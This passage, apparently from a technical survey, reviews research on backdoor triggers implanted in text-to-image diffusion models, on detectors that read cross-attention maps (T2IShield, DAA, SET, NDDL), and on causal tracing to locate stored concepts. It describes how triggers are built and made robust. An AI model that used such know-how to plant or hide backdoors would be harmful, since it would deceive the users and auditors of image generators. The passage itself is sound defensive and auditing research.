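Most of these experiments pair an unusual trigger with a fixed picture or one obvious change. The results are easy to score, because a zebra is easy to tell from a beautiful cat, but few natural associations are so clear-cut. In *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier work for relying on unnatural prompts that people can't easily read.

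The triggers are odd for practical reasons. Huang and colleagues found that new tokens worked better than existing ones, and Chou and colleagues needed triggers that clearly changed the text vectors. Triggers made of common words can also affect ordinary prompts. When Zhai and colleagues used the phrase "I love diffusion" as a trigger, the target patch at first appeared for prompts that contained only part of the phrase. After they changed the training, the model responded only to the full phrase at the start of a prompt.

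Many implants are also fragile, while natural associations probably aren't. Chew and colleagues made small changes to prompts, such as replacing words with synonyms, introducing typing errors and converting look-alike characters back to Latin ones. The implants' success rates fell from 99–100% to between 0 and 30% across the three methods they tested. With the "beautiful car" link, the misspelling "beautful car" produced a car again. A model that draws a wheelchair for nearly every disabled person would presumably still do so despite a typing error. Tools that depend on this fragility may therefore work well on implants but poorly on natural associations.

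More recent work uses less artificial triggers. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), the trigger is a meaning that can be worded in different ways, and the link is again in cross-attention. Deleting words one at a time is unlikely to isolate such a trigger. An auditor's answer is also harder to score, because someone has to decide how closely it must match the intended meaning.

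Nearly all the papers on implanted links that Zhang and colleagues list in their survey used Stable Diffusion. A few used other models, such as Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF. Struppek and colleagues expected other text encoders to be just as vulnerable but did not test this.

Their paper also contains an early example of a subtle target. They linked the word "male" to extra attributes, so prompts containing it produced otherwise normal pictures of men with those attributes. This is much more like the biases that models pick up from ordinary data than a picture of Rick Astley dancing is. An auditor could not detect it from a single picture, and could not distinguish it from a pre-existing bias without a clean reference model to compare against.

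## Cross-attention maps and the detection of implanted triggers

Most of the altered models in the last comparison would pass an image-quality check, so researchers have looked for signs of implanted associations inside the model, often in its cross-attention maps. Stable Diffusion computes these maps whenever it generates an image, and a detector can read them without a clean reference model. But an auditor needs to know what maps look like in an unaltered model to judge whether one is suspicious.

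### Word maps in an unaltered model

The lemon cake experiment showed that the maps affect the layout of an image. Hertz and colleagues also used them to control the effect of individual words. When they reused only the map for "butterfly" with new prompts, the butterfly kept its shape and appearance in each new setting. Multiplying a word's map by a number strengthened or weakened that word's effect, so they could make the ball in "a fluffy red ball" more or less fluffy. They also noticed that the early denoising steps determine the structure of the picture.

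Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, tested how well the maps match what is in the picture, using Stable Diffusion 2.0. The cross-attention layers work at different resolutions, so the researchers first enlarged every map to the size of the image. They then added up all the maps for a word k:

D_k(x, y) = Σ M_k(x, y)

The heat map is the sum of the attention maps from every layer, every attention head (one of the parallel calculations within a layer) and every denoising step. To turn it into an outline, the researchers kept the pixels that reached a set fraction of the map's highest value, and a fraction of 0.4 worked best. This method treats all heads alike, but *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) gets better maps by selecting the heads that respond most to the concept being mapped.

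To test the maps, Tang and colleagues generated 100 pictures from ordinary photo captions and 100 from captions with randomly swapped nouns. They outlined each named object by hand and compared the outlines with the maps. The score is the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers.

| Method | Ordinary captions | Swapped nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image as the outline | 21.1% | 19.3% |
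| STEGO, trained without outlines | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| DAAM, fraction of 0.4 | 60.7% | 58.3% |
| CLIPSeg, trained on outlines | 71.6% | 70.9% |

The maps therefore locate objects fairly well, even in unusual scenes that the model probably never saw in training. People also rated the maps for other kinds of words. More than 90% of the ratings for adjectives, verbs and nouns were "fair" or better. For numerals and adverbs, the figure was more than 80%.

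However, the maps of unrelated words in the same prompt also overlapped, by 47.5% on average by the same measure. In a prompt about a rusty shovel in a clean shed, the map for "rusty" covered much of the picture, and the shed didn't look clean. The maps for two similar things, such as a giraffe and a zebra, overlapped by 46.7% on average, compared with 22.9% for less similar pairs such as a cake and a bus. The model also failed more often on the similar pairs, typically by drawing only one of the two animals. Nobody had implanted anything in this model, so a detector that treats overlapping maps as a warning sign is likely to raise some false alarms.

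### Maps that look alike

In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such a detector. They worked with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and two kinds of implant from the last section: look-alike characters linked to a new prompt in the text encoder, and words linked to a fixed picture through a LoRA. In an ordinary prompt, the map for "lantern" is strongest around the lantern and the map for "table" around the table. When the prompt contained a trigger, the maps of all the words had much the same structure. The researchers attribute this to the trigger having to suppress the other words to produce its target.

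Their simpler detector measures this similarity with one number. It averages each token's maps over 50 denoising steps to get M_i, averages those over all L tokens to get M̄, and calculates

F = (1/L) Σ ‖M_i − M̄‖

where ‖·‖ means squaring every entry, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Suppose a prompt has two words and each map has only 2 × 2 cells. The first word's map has a 1 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere, and the second has its 1 in the bottom right. The average map then has 0.5 in both of those cells. Each word's map differs from it by 0.5 in two cells, so F = √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71. If both words had their peak in the same cell, each map would equal the average and F would be 0. Real maps have many more cells, and the researchers flagged any prompt that scored below 2.5.

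F measures how much the maps differ but not in what way. The second detector keeps more detail. It condenses each map to a list of 20 numbers, S_i, and computes the covariance matrix

C = (1/(L − 1)) Σ (S_i − S̄)(S_i − S̄)ᵀ

which records how much each of the 20 numbers varies from word to word and which of them vary together. After taking the logarithm of this matrix, the detector applies a linear classifier, which draws a boundary between ordinary and triggering prompts. It learns the boundary from labelled examples of both.

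The researchers trained the classifier on 3,000 ordinary prompts and 3,000 triggering ones, with eight kinds of trigger. They tested both detectors on another 3,000 of each, with eight other triggers and different targets. The detectors therefore had to recognise new triggers, but only ones implanted by the same two methods.

In the results, precision is the share of flagged prompts that contained a trigger, and recall is the share of prompts containing a trigger that the detector flagged. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

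| Implant and detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder, similarity score F | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| Text encoder, covariance classifier | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| LoRA, similarity score F | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, covariance classifier | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% |

The covariance classifier reached an F1 of 88.9% averaged over the two implants, and the simpler score reached 86.5%. The difference comes from the LoRA implants, where the maps had a similar structure but still varied in strength from word to word, as maps do in ordinary prompts.

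The precision figures imply many false alarms. If each test had as many ordinary prompts as triggering ones, as the test set did overall, the simpler score flagged about half of the ordinary prompts in the LoRA test, and the covariance classifier flagged nearly a quarter. The classifier's best result, on the text encoder implants, implies a false alarm rate of about 3%. Real users would rarely type a trigger. If one prompt in 1,000 contained one, even a 3% rate would mean about 30 false alarms for every triggering prompt.

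The covariance classifier also did worse on an implanting method missing from its training examples. When trained only on text encoder implants, it scored an F1 of 79.0% on LoRA implants, and it scored 79.7% with the two methods swapped.

### Searching for the trigger word

T2IShield also tries to identify the trigger in a flagged prompt, using generated pictures instead of attention maps. Suppose "lantern" always produces the same picture of a kingfisher. The search generates a picture from "a lantern on a wooden table", then one from the first half, "a lantern on". Both show the kingfisher, so the trigger must be in the first half. The search splits that half and repeats the process until one token is left. If neither half of a prompt reproduces the original picture, the search treats the prompt as a false alarm.

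The researchers used CLIP to judge whether two pictures were similar enough. On 1,000 triggering prompts and 1,000 ordinary ones, the search had an F1 of 86.4%. It took about 39 seconds per prompt, compared with 14 seconds to generate one image on the same graphics card, so it is practical only for prompts that another detector has already flagged.

The search relies on one half of the prompt containing the whole trigger. If the prompt is split between "beautiful" and "cat", neither half will contain the trigger "beautiful cat" or produce the target, though this may not happen often with short triggers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, retested the search and found that it identified the whole trigger in 86.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger, 81.3% with the two-word trigger "cool car" and 73.8% when the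 trigger was a sentence. The search should also work best when the target is a fixed picture, because if the trigger only adds a hat or a watercolour style, removing half the prompt will change the rest of the picture.

### How fast the maps change

Some implants leave no such static signature in the maps, so the T2IShield team looked at how the maps change during denoising. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the signal from the end-of-prompt token, which carries information about the whole prompt.

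With an ordinary prompt, attention gradually moves from this marker to the important words, so the marker's map changes faster than the others. With a triggering prompt, it tends to change more slowly. The simpler of two detectors, DAA-I, measures the change in each map from one step to the next and adds up

‖change in the marker's map‖ − average ‖change in the other maps‖

over a few steps. It flags the prompt if the total falls below a threshold close to zero. DAA-S, the more elaborate version, also takes into account how similar the maps are to each other. It treats them as a network in which similar maps influence each other more, and solves a differential equation to see how each one evolves.

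Both detectors need only the first five or six denoising steps, so they can stop the model before it finishes the image. They take 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per prompt, compared with about 3.2 seconds for T2IShield's detectors.

The researchers tested the detectors on five methods of implanting triggers in Stable Diffusion v1.4. For each method, they used four triggers for training and two others for testing. They made the ordinary prompts by removing the triggers from the prompts that contained them, so a detector couldn't succeed by recognising a prompt's topic. They also left out prompts in which the trigger had failed to produce its target.

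The table gives F1 followed by AUC. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen triggering prompt a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. Unlike F1, it doesn't depend on where the researchers set the threshold.

| Trigger and location of the link | Similarity score F | Covariance classifier | DAA-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike character, text encoder | 96.9 / 100.0 | 97.6 / 99.6 | 99.0 / 99.8 |
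| Word, LoRA | 80.0 / 88.9 | 88.0 / 95.8 | 96.5 / 99.5 |
| Phrase, cross-attention matrices | 7.8 / 57.1 | 1.7 / 64.5 | 74.8 / 80.2 |
| Sentence pattern, text encoder | 0.7 / 94.1 | 0.0 / 81.5 | 66.7 / 97.5 |
| Invisible character, whole U-Net | 22.2 / 59.9 | 0.0 / 50.3 | 60.5 / 61.3 |
| Average | 41.5 / 80.0 | 37.5 / 78.3 | 79.5 / 87.7 |

The average F1 nearly doubled, from 41.5% to 79.5%, but this exaggerates the improvement. A detector that flagged every prompt in a test with equal numbers of triggered and ordinary prompts would have an F1 of 66.7%. DAA-S merely matched that score on the sentence pattern and scored lower on the invisible character. F1 also combines missed triggers and false alarms in one number, so the table doesn't show how many ordinary prompts each detector flagged.

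The AUC figures are more informative. For the invisible character, DAA-S was only slightly better than guessing. For the sentence pattern, the old similarity score had an AUC of 94.1% despite an F1 of 0.7%, so it ranked the prompts well but its threshold was wrong. An auditor who doesn't know how the trigger was implanted would have trouble setting the threshold correctly.

DAA carried over between related models. After training on Stable Diffusion v1.4, DAA-S still scored above 90% on v1.5 and on the heavily fine-tuned Realistic Vision. This test covered only look-alike characters in the text encoder, the easiest of the five implants.

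### Turning attention up and down

Both of these approaches watch the model while it runs normally. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, disturbed the attention instead and measured how the model responded. Their detector, called SET, multiplies the attention scores S by a factor λ before the softmax:

R_λ = softmax(λS)V

In the earlier lantern example, the usual weights were about 79%, 11% and 11%. Setting λ to 0.2 makes them more even, at 43%, 29% and 29%. Setting λ to 7 gives "lantern" practically all the weight. SET uses five values of λ from 0.2 to 20 and records for each how far the layer's output moves from normal during the first five denoising steps.

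Depending on the implant, triggering prompts make the output either more or less sensitive to scaling than ordinary prompts do. SET therefore trains a small network on 1,000 ordinary prompts, with no examples of triggers, so that the responses to these prompts cluster together. It then draws a boundary around the cluster and flags any prompt whose response falls outside it.

The researchers proved that, for factors close to 1, the two kinds of prompt will differ on average if a certain measure of sensitivity differs between them. The proof doesn't show that this measure differs for any particular implant, so the case for SET depends on its test results. The next table gives AUC, then accuracy, for the same five implanting methods.

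| Trigger and location of the link | Covariance classifier | DAA-S | SET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike character, text encoder | 99.9 / 98.4 | 96.0 / 94.3 | 99.6 / 97.9 |
| Word, LoRA | 96.1 / 86.8 | 82.0 / 85.5 | 99.6 / 96.9 |
| Phrase, cross-attention matrices | 45.0 / 49.7 | 76.6 / 65.0 | 83.4 / 65.1 |
| Sentence pattern, text encoder | 5.5 / 49.2 | 78.3 / 48.6 | 92.9 / 64.9 |
| Invisible character, whole U-Net | 99.8 / 97.0 | 97.3 / 98.0 | 99.9 / 99.3 |
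| Average | 69.3 / 76.2 | 86.0 / 78.3 | 95.1 / 84.8 |

SET has the best averages, but on the two hardest implants it misclassified about 35 of every 100 prompts, compared with 50 for guessing. Neither accuracy nor F1 separates false alarms from missed triggers.

The test of the phrase trigger is also flawed, because the triggering prompts all contained "beautiful cat" while the ordinary prompts were randomly selected photo captions. A detector could have done fairly well by picking out prompts about cats. Ordinary prompts about cats would have made a better comparison.

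A more serious concern is how much SET depends on its settings. The researchers changed one setting at a time and measured the average AUC again:

| Ordinary prompts used for training | AUC | Denoising steps used | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 37.8% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 800 | 61.8% | 3 | 42.0% |
| 1,000 | 95.1% | 5 | 95.1% |
| 1,200 | 44.5% | 7 | 68.3% |
| 1,500 | 70.1% | 9 | 30.8% |

Adding 200 ordinary prompts lowered the detector's score from 95.1% to worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that extra prompts can make the normal region too large, but this doesn't explain why the score rose again with 1,500. They found the best settings by testing on triggering prompts. An auditor with an unfamiliar model has no such prompts, and so could easily choose settings that don't work. The 95.1% is therefore probably closer to the best that SET can do than to what an auditor should expect.

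### Conflicting results for the same detector

Published tests of T2IShield disagree so much that it is hard to say which implants it can detect. The table compares AUC figures from three papers. The figures from the first two are for the covariance classifier, while the third gives a single result for T2IShield.

| Trigger and location of the link | Wang and colleagues, DAA | Li and colleagues, SET | Li and colleagues, NDDL |
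|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike character, text encoder | 99.6% | 99.9% | 86.1% |
| Phrase, cross-attention matrices | 64.5% | 45.0% | 85.8% |
| Invisible character, whole U-Net | 50.3% | 99.8% | 84.6% |
| Sentence pattern, text encoder | 81.5% | 5.5% | – |

For the whole U-Net, the same detector appears to perform at chance in one test and almost perfectly in another. The 5.5% for the sentence pattern is stranger, because it means the detector nearly always rated ordinary prompts as more suspicious than triggering ones. The maps differed between the two groups, but in the opposite direction to the one the detector was designed to find.

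The tests used different prompts, and the third used Stable Diffusion v1.5 instead of v1.4. The choice of ordinary prompts may matter most, since word maps also depend on a prompt's subject and length. Only the DAA test compared each triggering prompt with the same prompt without its trigger, which makes it the most convincing of the three. A detector's failure in one of these tests is weak evidence that an implant leaves no trace in the maps.

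The third paper, from September 2026, presents NDDL, a detector that uses more than attention. It learns from ordinary prompts how some statistics of the attention weights, the noisy image, and the network's predicted noise normally change between denoising steps. It flags a prompt when its forecast of the next step is badly wrong. To find the trigger, NDDL replaces each word with words that carry little meaning and checks whether the prompt becomes less suspicious.

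On Stable Diffusion v1.5, NDDL classified between 96.8% and 99.0% of prompts correctly for each of five implants. It identified the whole trigger in 98.5% of prompts when the trigger was "cool car" and in 89.2% when it was a sentence. The good results for NDDL, DAA and SET all come from the researchers who built each method, and the disagreements over T2IShield are a reason to wait for independent tests.

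### From a map to a cause

Like saliency tools for image classifiers, these detectors can find a trigger only when it appears in the input. They are therefore better suited to a company that runs an image generator and can check each prompt as it arrives.

An unusual map also doesn't show where the link is. Wang and colleagues found look-alike maps both when the link was in the text encoder and when it was in a LoRA. A text encoder implant leaves the cross-attention weights unchanged, so an auditor who searched those weights because of an unusual map wouldn't find it.

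Because the maps show attention weights and not value vectors, they can also miss part of a link in the cross-attention matrices, such as the phrase trigger in these tables. Li and colleagues give a small calculation that shows why their scaling test can pick up a change in the value vectors. Take two tokens with attention scores a and b, weights p₁ and p₂, and single numbers v₁ and v₂ as their values. The layer's output is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂. Near λ = 1, the output changes with λ at the rate

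p₁p₂(a − b)(v₁ − v₂)

If the scores are 2 and 0, the weights are about 88% and 12%. With values of 1 and 0, the rate is 0.21. Changing the first value from 1 to 3 raises the rate to 0.63 but leaves both weights, and therefore the map, unchanged. Removing the value vectors from SET's measurements lowered its average AUC from 95.1% to 37.5%. This fits the calculation but is weaker evidence than it seems, because training on 1,200 prompts instead of 1,000 caused a similar drop.

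NDDL's results suggest the same. In a test with the whole U-Net implant, it classified 63.5% of prompts correctly using only the attention statistics, 89.8% with the noisy image added, and 99% with all three kinds of measurement. NDDL summarises the attention in one layer with four statistics, so the full maps may contain more information than those statistics capture.

Auditors could test whether a link works through the maps by adapting Hertz and colleagues' method. They would generate an image from a triggering prompt while imposing the maps from the same prompt without the trigger. If the kingfisher still appeared, the maps would not be necessary for the link, and the value vectors would be the most likely route. If it disappeared, the maps would be part of the cause. Anyone who wants to explain or remove the link needs this answer, but a reliable correlation is enough to flag a prompt.

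### Maps in joint-attention models

In joint-attention models such as FLUX.1, the text vectors change from layer to layer, so getting the map of a new word would mean adding it to the prompt, which would change the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by running extra concept words through FLUX.1 alongside the prompt. These words can attend to the image and to each other, but the image and the prompt do not attend to them, so the picture stays the same. The method uses the model's existing weights without further training.

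The method makes a map by comparing the attention output for each image patch with the attention output for the concept word. These outputs depend on both the attention weights and the value vectors.

The researchers tested the maps on 4,276 photographs with known outlines. They added noise to each photograph, ran it through FLUX.1 and supplied the name of the main object and some background words, such as "grass" and "sky".

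| Model and type of map | Correct pixels | Overlap with the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2, DAAM | 64.5% | 47.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, DAAM | 78.5% | 64.6% |
| FLUX.1, value vectors | 45.8% | 29.7% |
| FLUX.1, attention weights | 74.9% | 59.9% |
| FLUX.1, attention outputs | 83.1% | 71.0% |

Joint-attention models therefore have comparable maps, and the best of these maps outline objects more accurately than DAAM does in the older models. The advantage was larger for photographs with several kinds of object, where the overlap was 51.4% for the attention outputs, 27.0% for the attention weights and 11.0% for DAAM with Stable Diffusion XL.

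An auditor could use ConceptAttention to look for "kingfisher" in a picture whose prompt mentions only a lantern. That could help when the target is hard to see, but the auditor has to supply the word first. The tests on photographs also measured only how well the maps locate objects in an unaltered model, so we can't tell from them how the maps would look in a model with an implanted association.

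Li and colleagues tested NDDL on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model that uses joint attention, after implanting a look-alike character as the trigger. NDDL classified 91.2% of prompts correctly and identified the whole trigger in 87.5% of triggering prompts, compared with 98.2% and 96.0% for the same kind of implant in Stable Diffusion v1.5. Look-alike characters were among the easiest triggers to detect in the older models, and accuracy may drop more for harder ones.

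## Causal tracing and the search for where a concept is stored

Most research on where an image model stores an association concerns concepts learned in ordinary training, such as dogs or Van Gogh's style. The main method is causal tracing, which researchers borrowed from work on language models. They corrupt the model's input, restore one internal state at a time, and see which restoration recovers the original output.

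### Damaging a prompt and repairing one layer

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion v1.4. In the clean run, the model generates a picture from a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" while the researchers record the activity of every layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh" before these enter the text encoder, and the style disappears from the picture. The restored run repeats the corrupted one, except that the researchers copy one layer's activity from the clean run at every denoising step. If the picture looks like a Van Gogh again, that layer's activity was enough to restore the style.

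They repeated this for each of 70 layers in the U-Net. In the text encoder, they worked at a finer scale and restored the state of a single token at a single layer.

CLIP scored how well each restored picture x matched the original caption c. The effect of restoring layer a is

|CLIP(x_restored(a), c) − CLIP(x_corrupted, c)|

If the corrupted picture scores 0.20 and the restored one 0.28, the effect is 0.08. For a given caption, the corrupted picture is the same whichever layer the researchers restore, so they ranked the layers by the restored picture's score. To choose a cutoff, they asked people to judge restored pictures for ten prompts per attribute, and used the lowest average score of any layer that passed this human check.

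The main test used 168 captions about objects, 560 about styles, 560 about colours and 56 about actions. The researchers left out viewpoint and the number of objects because the model often got these wrong even in clean runs. Tracing only makes sense when the clean run reliably produces the concept, as it should for implants with a high trigger success rate.

In the U-Net, many different layers could restore a concept, and the set of layers depended on the attribute.

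| Attribute | A U-Net layer that restored it |
|---|---|
| Style | The first self-attention layer, where image positions draw on each other |
| Action | The cross-attention layer in the middle of the network |
| Object | A convolutional block in the first half |
| Colour | A feedforward layer in the first half |

The second half of the U-Net contained more of these layers than the first half or the middle. Surprisingly, few of them were cross-attention layers, although the text enters the U-Net only there. This may be because repairing one cross-attention layer leaves the others supplying damaged text, while a convolutional block may already hold a partly formed object, such as a dog. Basu and colleagues also restored one such block and replaced the entire prompt with noise in every later cross-attention layer. The right objects still appeared, so information about them had already passed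 from the text into the developing image.

### One decisive state in the text encoder

The text encoder gave a much simpler result. For all four attributes, only the output of the first self-attention layer at the last subject token restored the picture. In "a house in the style of Van Gogh", the subject is "Van Gogh" and its last token is "Gogh". The researchers found the same result in Stable Diffusion v2.1, which has a larger CLIP encoder.

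Later tokens, including the marker that closes the prompt, also draw on "Gogh" at every layer, so the finished vector for "Gogh" may not carry the style into the U-Net by itself. An early repair reaches all of these tokens, while a late one probably comes after they have picked up damaged information.

Experiments on the encoder's output support this explanation. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, studied 458 prompts for which Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduces a training picture. The model takes 77 tokens and fills the unused places in a short prompt with copies of the closing marker. When the researchers set all the word vectors to zero and kept the markers, the pictures scored 0.42 for similarity to the originals, on a measure where they treat about 0.5 as almost no visible difference. When they kept the word vectors and set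 the markers to zero, the score was 0.04. An auditor who examined only the finished vector for "lantern" could therefore miss most of what the word contributes to the picture.

### Editing the model at that state

If one small part of the text encoder determines how a concept comes out, changing that part should change the concept. Basu and colleagues tested this with an editing method called Diff-QuickFix, which alters a single weight matrix, the last one in the first self-attention layer. To remove Van Gogh's style, they wanted the matrix to treat "Van Gogh" the way it already treated "painting". They looked for the matrix W that minimises

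Σ ‖Wkᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ‖W − W′‖²

Here kᵢ is the matrix's input for the i-th caption about Van Gogh, vᵢ is the output of the old matrix W′ for the matching caption about a painting, and λ sets how strongly the new matrix must resemble the old one. For example, suppose the matrices and vectors are single numbers, with an old weight of 1, an input of 1 and a desired output of 3. With λ = 1 the best new weight is 2, which gives an output halfway between the old and desired ones. With λ = 0.1 the best new weight is about 2.8.

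The edit takes less than a second because it needs no training. It also updated facts. After an edit to "the President of the United States", the pictures' CLIP similarity to Donald Trump, who was no longer president at the time, fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and their similarity to Joe Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Removing the styles of 50 artists at once lowered the pictures' similarity to the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21.

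The researchers then made the same edits at the other 11 self-attention layers, and the pictures hardly changed. This is good evidence that tracing had found a place that matters, though tracing and editing results may not match in language models.

However, the edit changed how the model processes certain words and left the U-Net able to generate the concept. The prompt "Starry Night painting", which doesn't mention Van Gogh, still produced his style. After an edit that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in pictures of Parisian scenery.

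### SDXL and DeepFloyd

The single decisive state did not turn up in every model. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tracing on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which combines two CLIP-type encoders, and on DeepFloyd, which uses a language model called T5. It found no such state in the text encoders of either model. Only about 5% of the layers in SDXL's U-Net could restore a concept, and DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strong candidates.

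They therefore turned to a different experiment, LocoGen, which changes the prompt given to some cross-attention layers. Most layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few adjacent ones receive "a house in the style of a painting". If the style disappears from the image, those few layers control it. The search covers only adjacent layers because there are too many combinations of layers to test them all. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, which gives 68 groups of three adjacent layers but 54,740 groups of any three.

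Groups of two to five layers were enough in most models. The table shows where each group begins, counting only cross-attention layers. "Facts" are questions about who holds an office, such as who the British monarch is.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |
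| DeepFloyd | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt |

In a check by five people, 92.6% of judgements agreed that the attribute had changed.

The 2023 paper found that cross-attention layers mattered little, but a later experiment suggested that a few of them control whole attributes. The two experiments test different things. Restoring a layer tests whether it is sufficient to bring back a concept by itself, while changing its input tests whether it is necessary. A cross-attention layer can be necessary even if restoring it alone doesn't bring the concept back, and a convolutional block that does bring it back may not be the only one that can.

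OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from Midjourney, another image generator. The controlling layers stayed in the same places, which suggests that their position depends more on the architecture than on the fine-tuning data. An auditor might be able to locate these layers once in a clean model and look in the same places in its fine-tuned versions, at least for concepts that both models learned in the same way. An association that someone added later might be stored elsewhere.

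In DeepFloyd, the layers that matter vary from fact to fact. Knowledge of the British monarch depended on layers starting at 6, and knowledge of the US president on layers starting at 12. Edits at these layers also worked poorly. Basu and colleagues attribute this to DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5, which processes a prompt in both directions, so information about a subject doesn't collect at the subject's last token.

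In Stable Diffusion v1.5, researchers narrowed the search further, from a controlling layer to neurons within it. They compared the activity of the layer's 1,280 neurons on prompts with and without an artist's name, then switched off the 50 or 100 that differed most. This removed the style but also reduced picture quality, probably because the same neurons serve other purposes.

### Diffusion transformers

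LocoGen's swap can't be applied directly to joint-attention models, where earlier layers change the text vectors before a late layer receives them. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, solved this by first running the second prompt through the whole model. They saved the keys and values that its text produced at each layer, then inserted them one layer at a time while generating from the first prompt.

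They used this method to find the attention layers that determine the words inside a picture, such as those on a sign. These were three of 70 layers in SDXL, one of 22 in DeepFloyd and one of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3, in each case less than 1% of the model's parameters. DeepFloyd therefore has a clear location for lettering, although it has no fixed location for facts.

The effect was uneven. The researchers used text recognition software to score how well the lettering matched a given word. In Stable Diffusion 3, inserting a prompt with a new word lowered the old word's score from 0.54 to 0.27 but raised the new word's score only from 0.23 to 0.33. In DeepFloyd, the new word's score rose from 0.24 to 0.48.

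Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for a wider range of concepts in three transformer models: PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX. For each block, they measured how much a word contributes to each image position:

contribution = ‖Σ aₕ vₕ Wₕ‖

The sum runs over the attention heads. For each head, aₕ is the attention weight, vₕ is the word's value vector, and Wₕ is the matrix that turns the result into the layer's output. With one head and Wₕ left out, a word with an attention weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 10 contributes 1. A word with a weight of 0.5 and a vector of length 1 contributes 0.5, but an attention map would rank it higher.

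The researchers averaged each block's contribution over image positions, prompts and starting noise, and picked the blocks with the highest averages. They checked the choice by giving those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" in place of "the Batman walking through a desert".

In SANA, most knowledge was in a narrow set of the model's ten blocks, while in PixArt-α it was spread over more of the 28. The type of concept mattered too. In FLUX, giving the chosen blocks a neutral prompt removed copyrighted characters, places and celebrities far more effectively than animals. In PixArt-α, Picasso's style typically needed six to eight blocks, while Van Gogh's needed about 12.

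Zarei and colleagues report that four blocks were enough to remove the recognisable style of about 80% of artists, though this figure depends heavily on what counts as recognisable. In another test, on PixArt-α, they tried every group of six adjacent blocks, and the best group lowered the average style score only from 0.85 to 0.77. Their own method nearly matched this, reaching 0.78 in about a twenty-eighth of the time, but neither search removed most of the style as measured by this score.

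*TexTailor* (2026) analysed FLUX on 633 prompts about colour, shape and spatial relations. All three behaved alike across the model's blocks, and removing block 18 did particular damage. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also identified block 18 of FLUX.1 as the one that writes attributes such as facial expression and season into the image. Block 18 may matter because of its position. FLUX.1 has 19 blocks with separate weights for text and image, followed by 38 with shared weights. If the count starts at zero, block 18 is the last block with separate weights.

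The second of these papers also shows that measuring activity instead of effects can mislead. In block 18, a handful of image patches had activity about 100 times the median. Removing them had no effect on the attribute, and their positions depended mostly on the picture's content and starting noise. An auditor who looked for the most active part of a suspicious picture could easily pick these patches.

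Findings about particular blocks in one transformer may not hold in another. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 with FLUX.1-dev and found that blocks in both models affected particular attributes, but the positions of those blocks did not match.

Researchers have begun to use similar interventions on FLUX.2. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) takes the text vectors after a given block and inserts them into a run with an empty prompt, so the resulting image shows what the vectors contain. The experiments concern editing with reference photographs, but the technique could interest auditors because it doesn't require naming a concept in advance. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trace learned features, which are smaller units than layers, from one block to the next in a fast version of FLUX.1. Even so, *Understanding AI from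 the Inside* (2026), a November survey, describes mechanistic understanding of diffusion models as still lacking.

### A caption tied to one training picture

None of these concepts is much like an implant. Van Gogh's style, for example, comes from many pictures and affects many prompts. A memorised training picture is more like an implant, because one caption reliably produces one image.

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, searched Stable Diffusion v1.4 for the neurons responsible for memorised content. They started from 500 captions known to trigger it. Some captions made the model reproduce a whole training image (verbatim memorisation), and others only its general composition (template memorisation).

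The researchers needed a quick way to measure memorisation. The network's first denoising step usually depends strongly on the starting noise, but with a memorised caption it heads towards the same picture every time. They compared the first step across several random starts and treated a caption as memorised if the similarity between the steps exceeded a threshold they had set using 50,000 other captions.

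The search, called NeMo, covers the value vectors in the cross-attention layers of the U-Net's first half and middle. It looks for neurons that respond unusually strongly to the caption, using the score

z = (a − μ)/σ

where a is the neuron's activity on the caption, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on ordinary captions. A neuron with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 that reaches 5 has a score of 6. NeMo first switches off every neuron with a score beyond 5 in either direction. If the first steps are still too alike, it gradually lowers the bar and adds the most active neurons in each layer. It then switches neurons back on, first by layer and then individually, and keeps only those whose return would bring the memorisation back.

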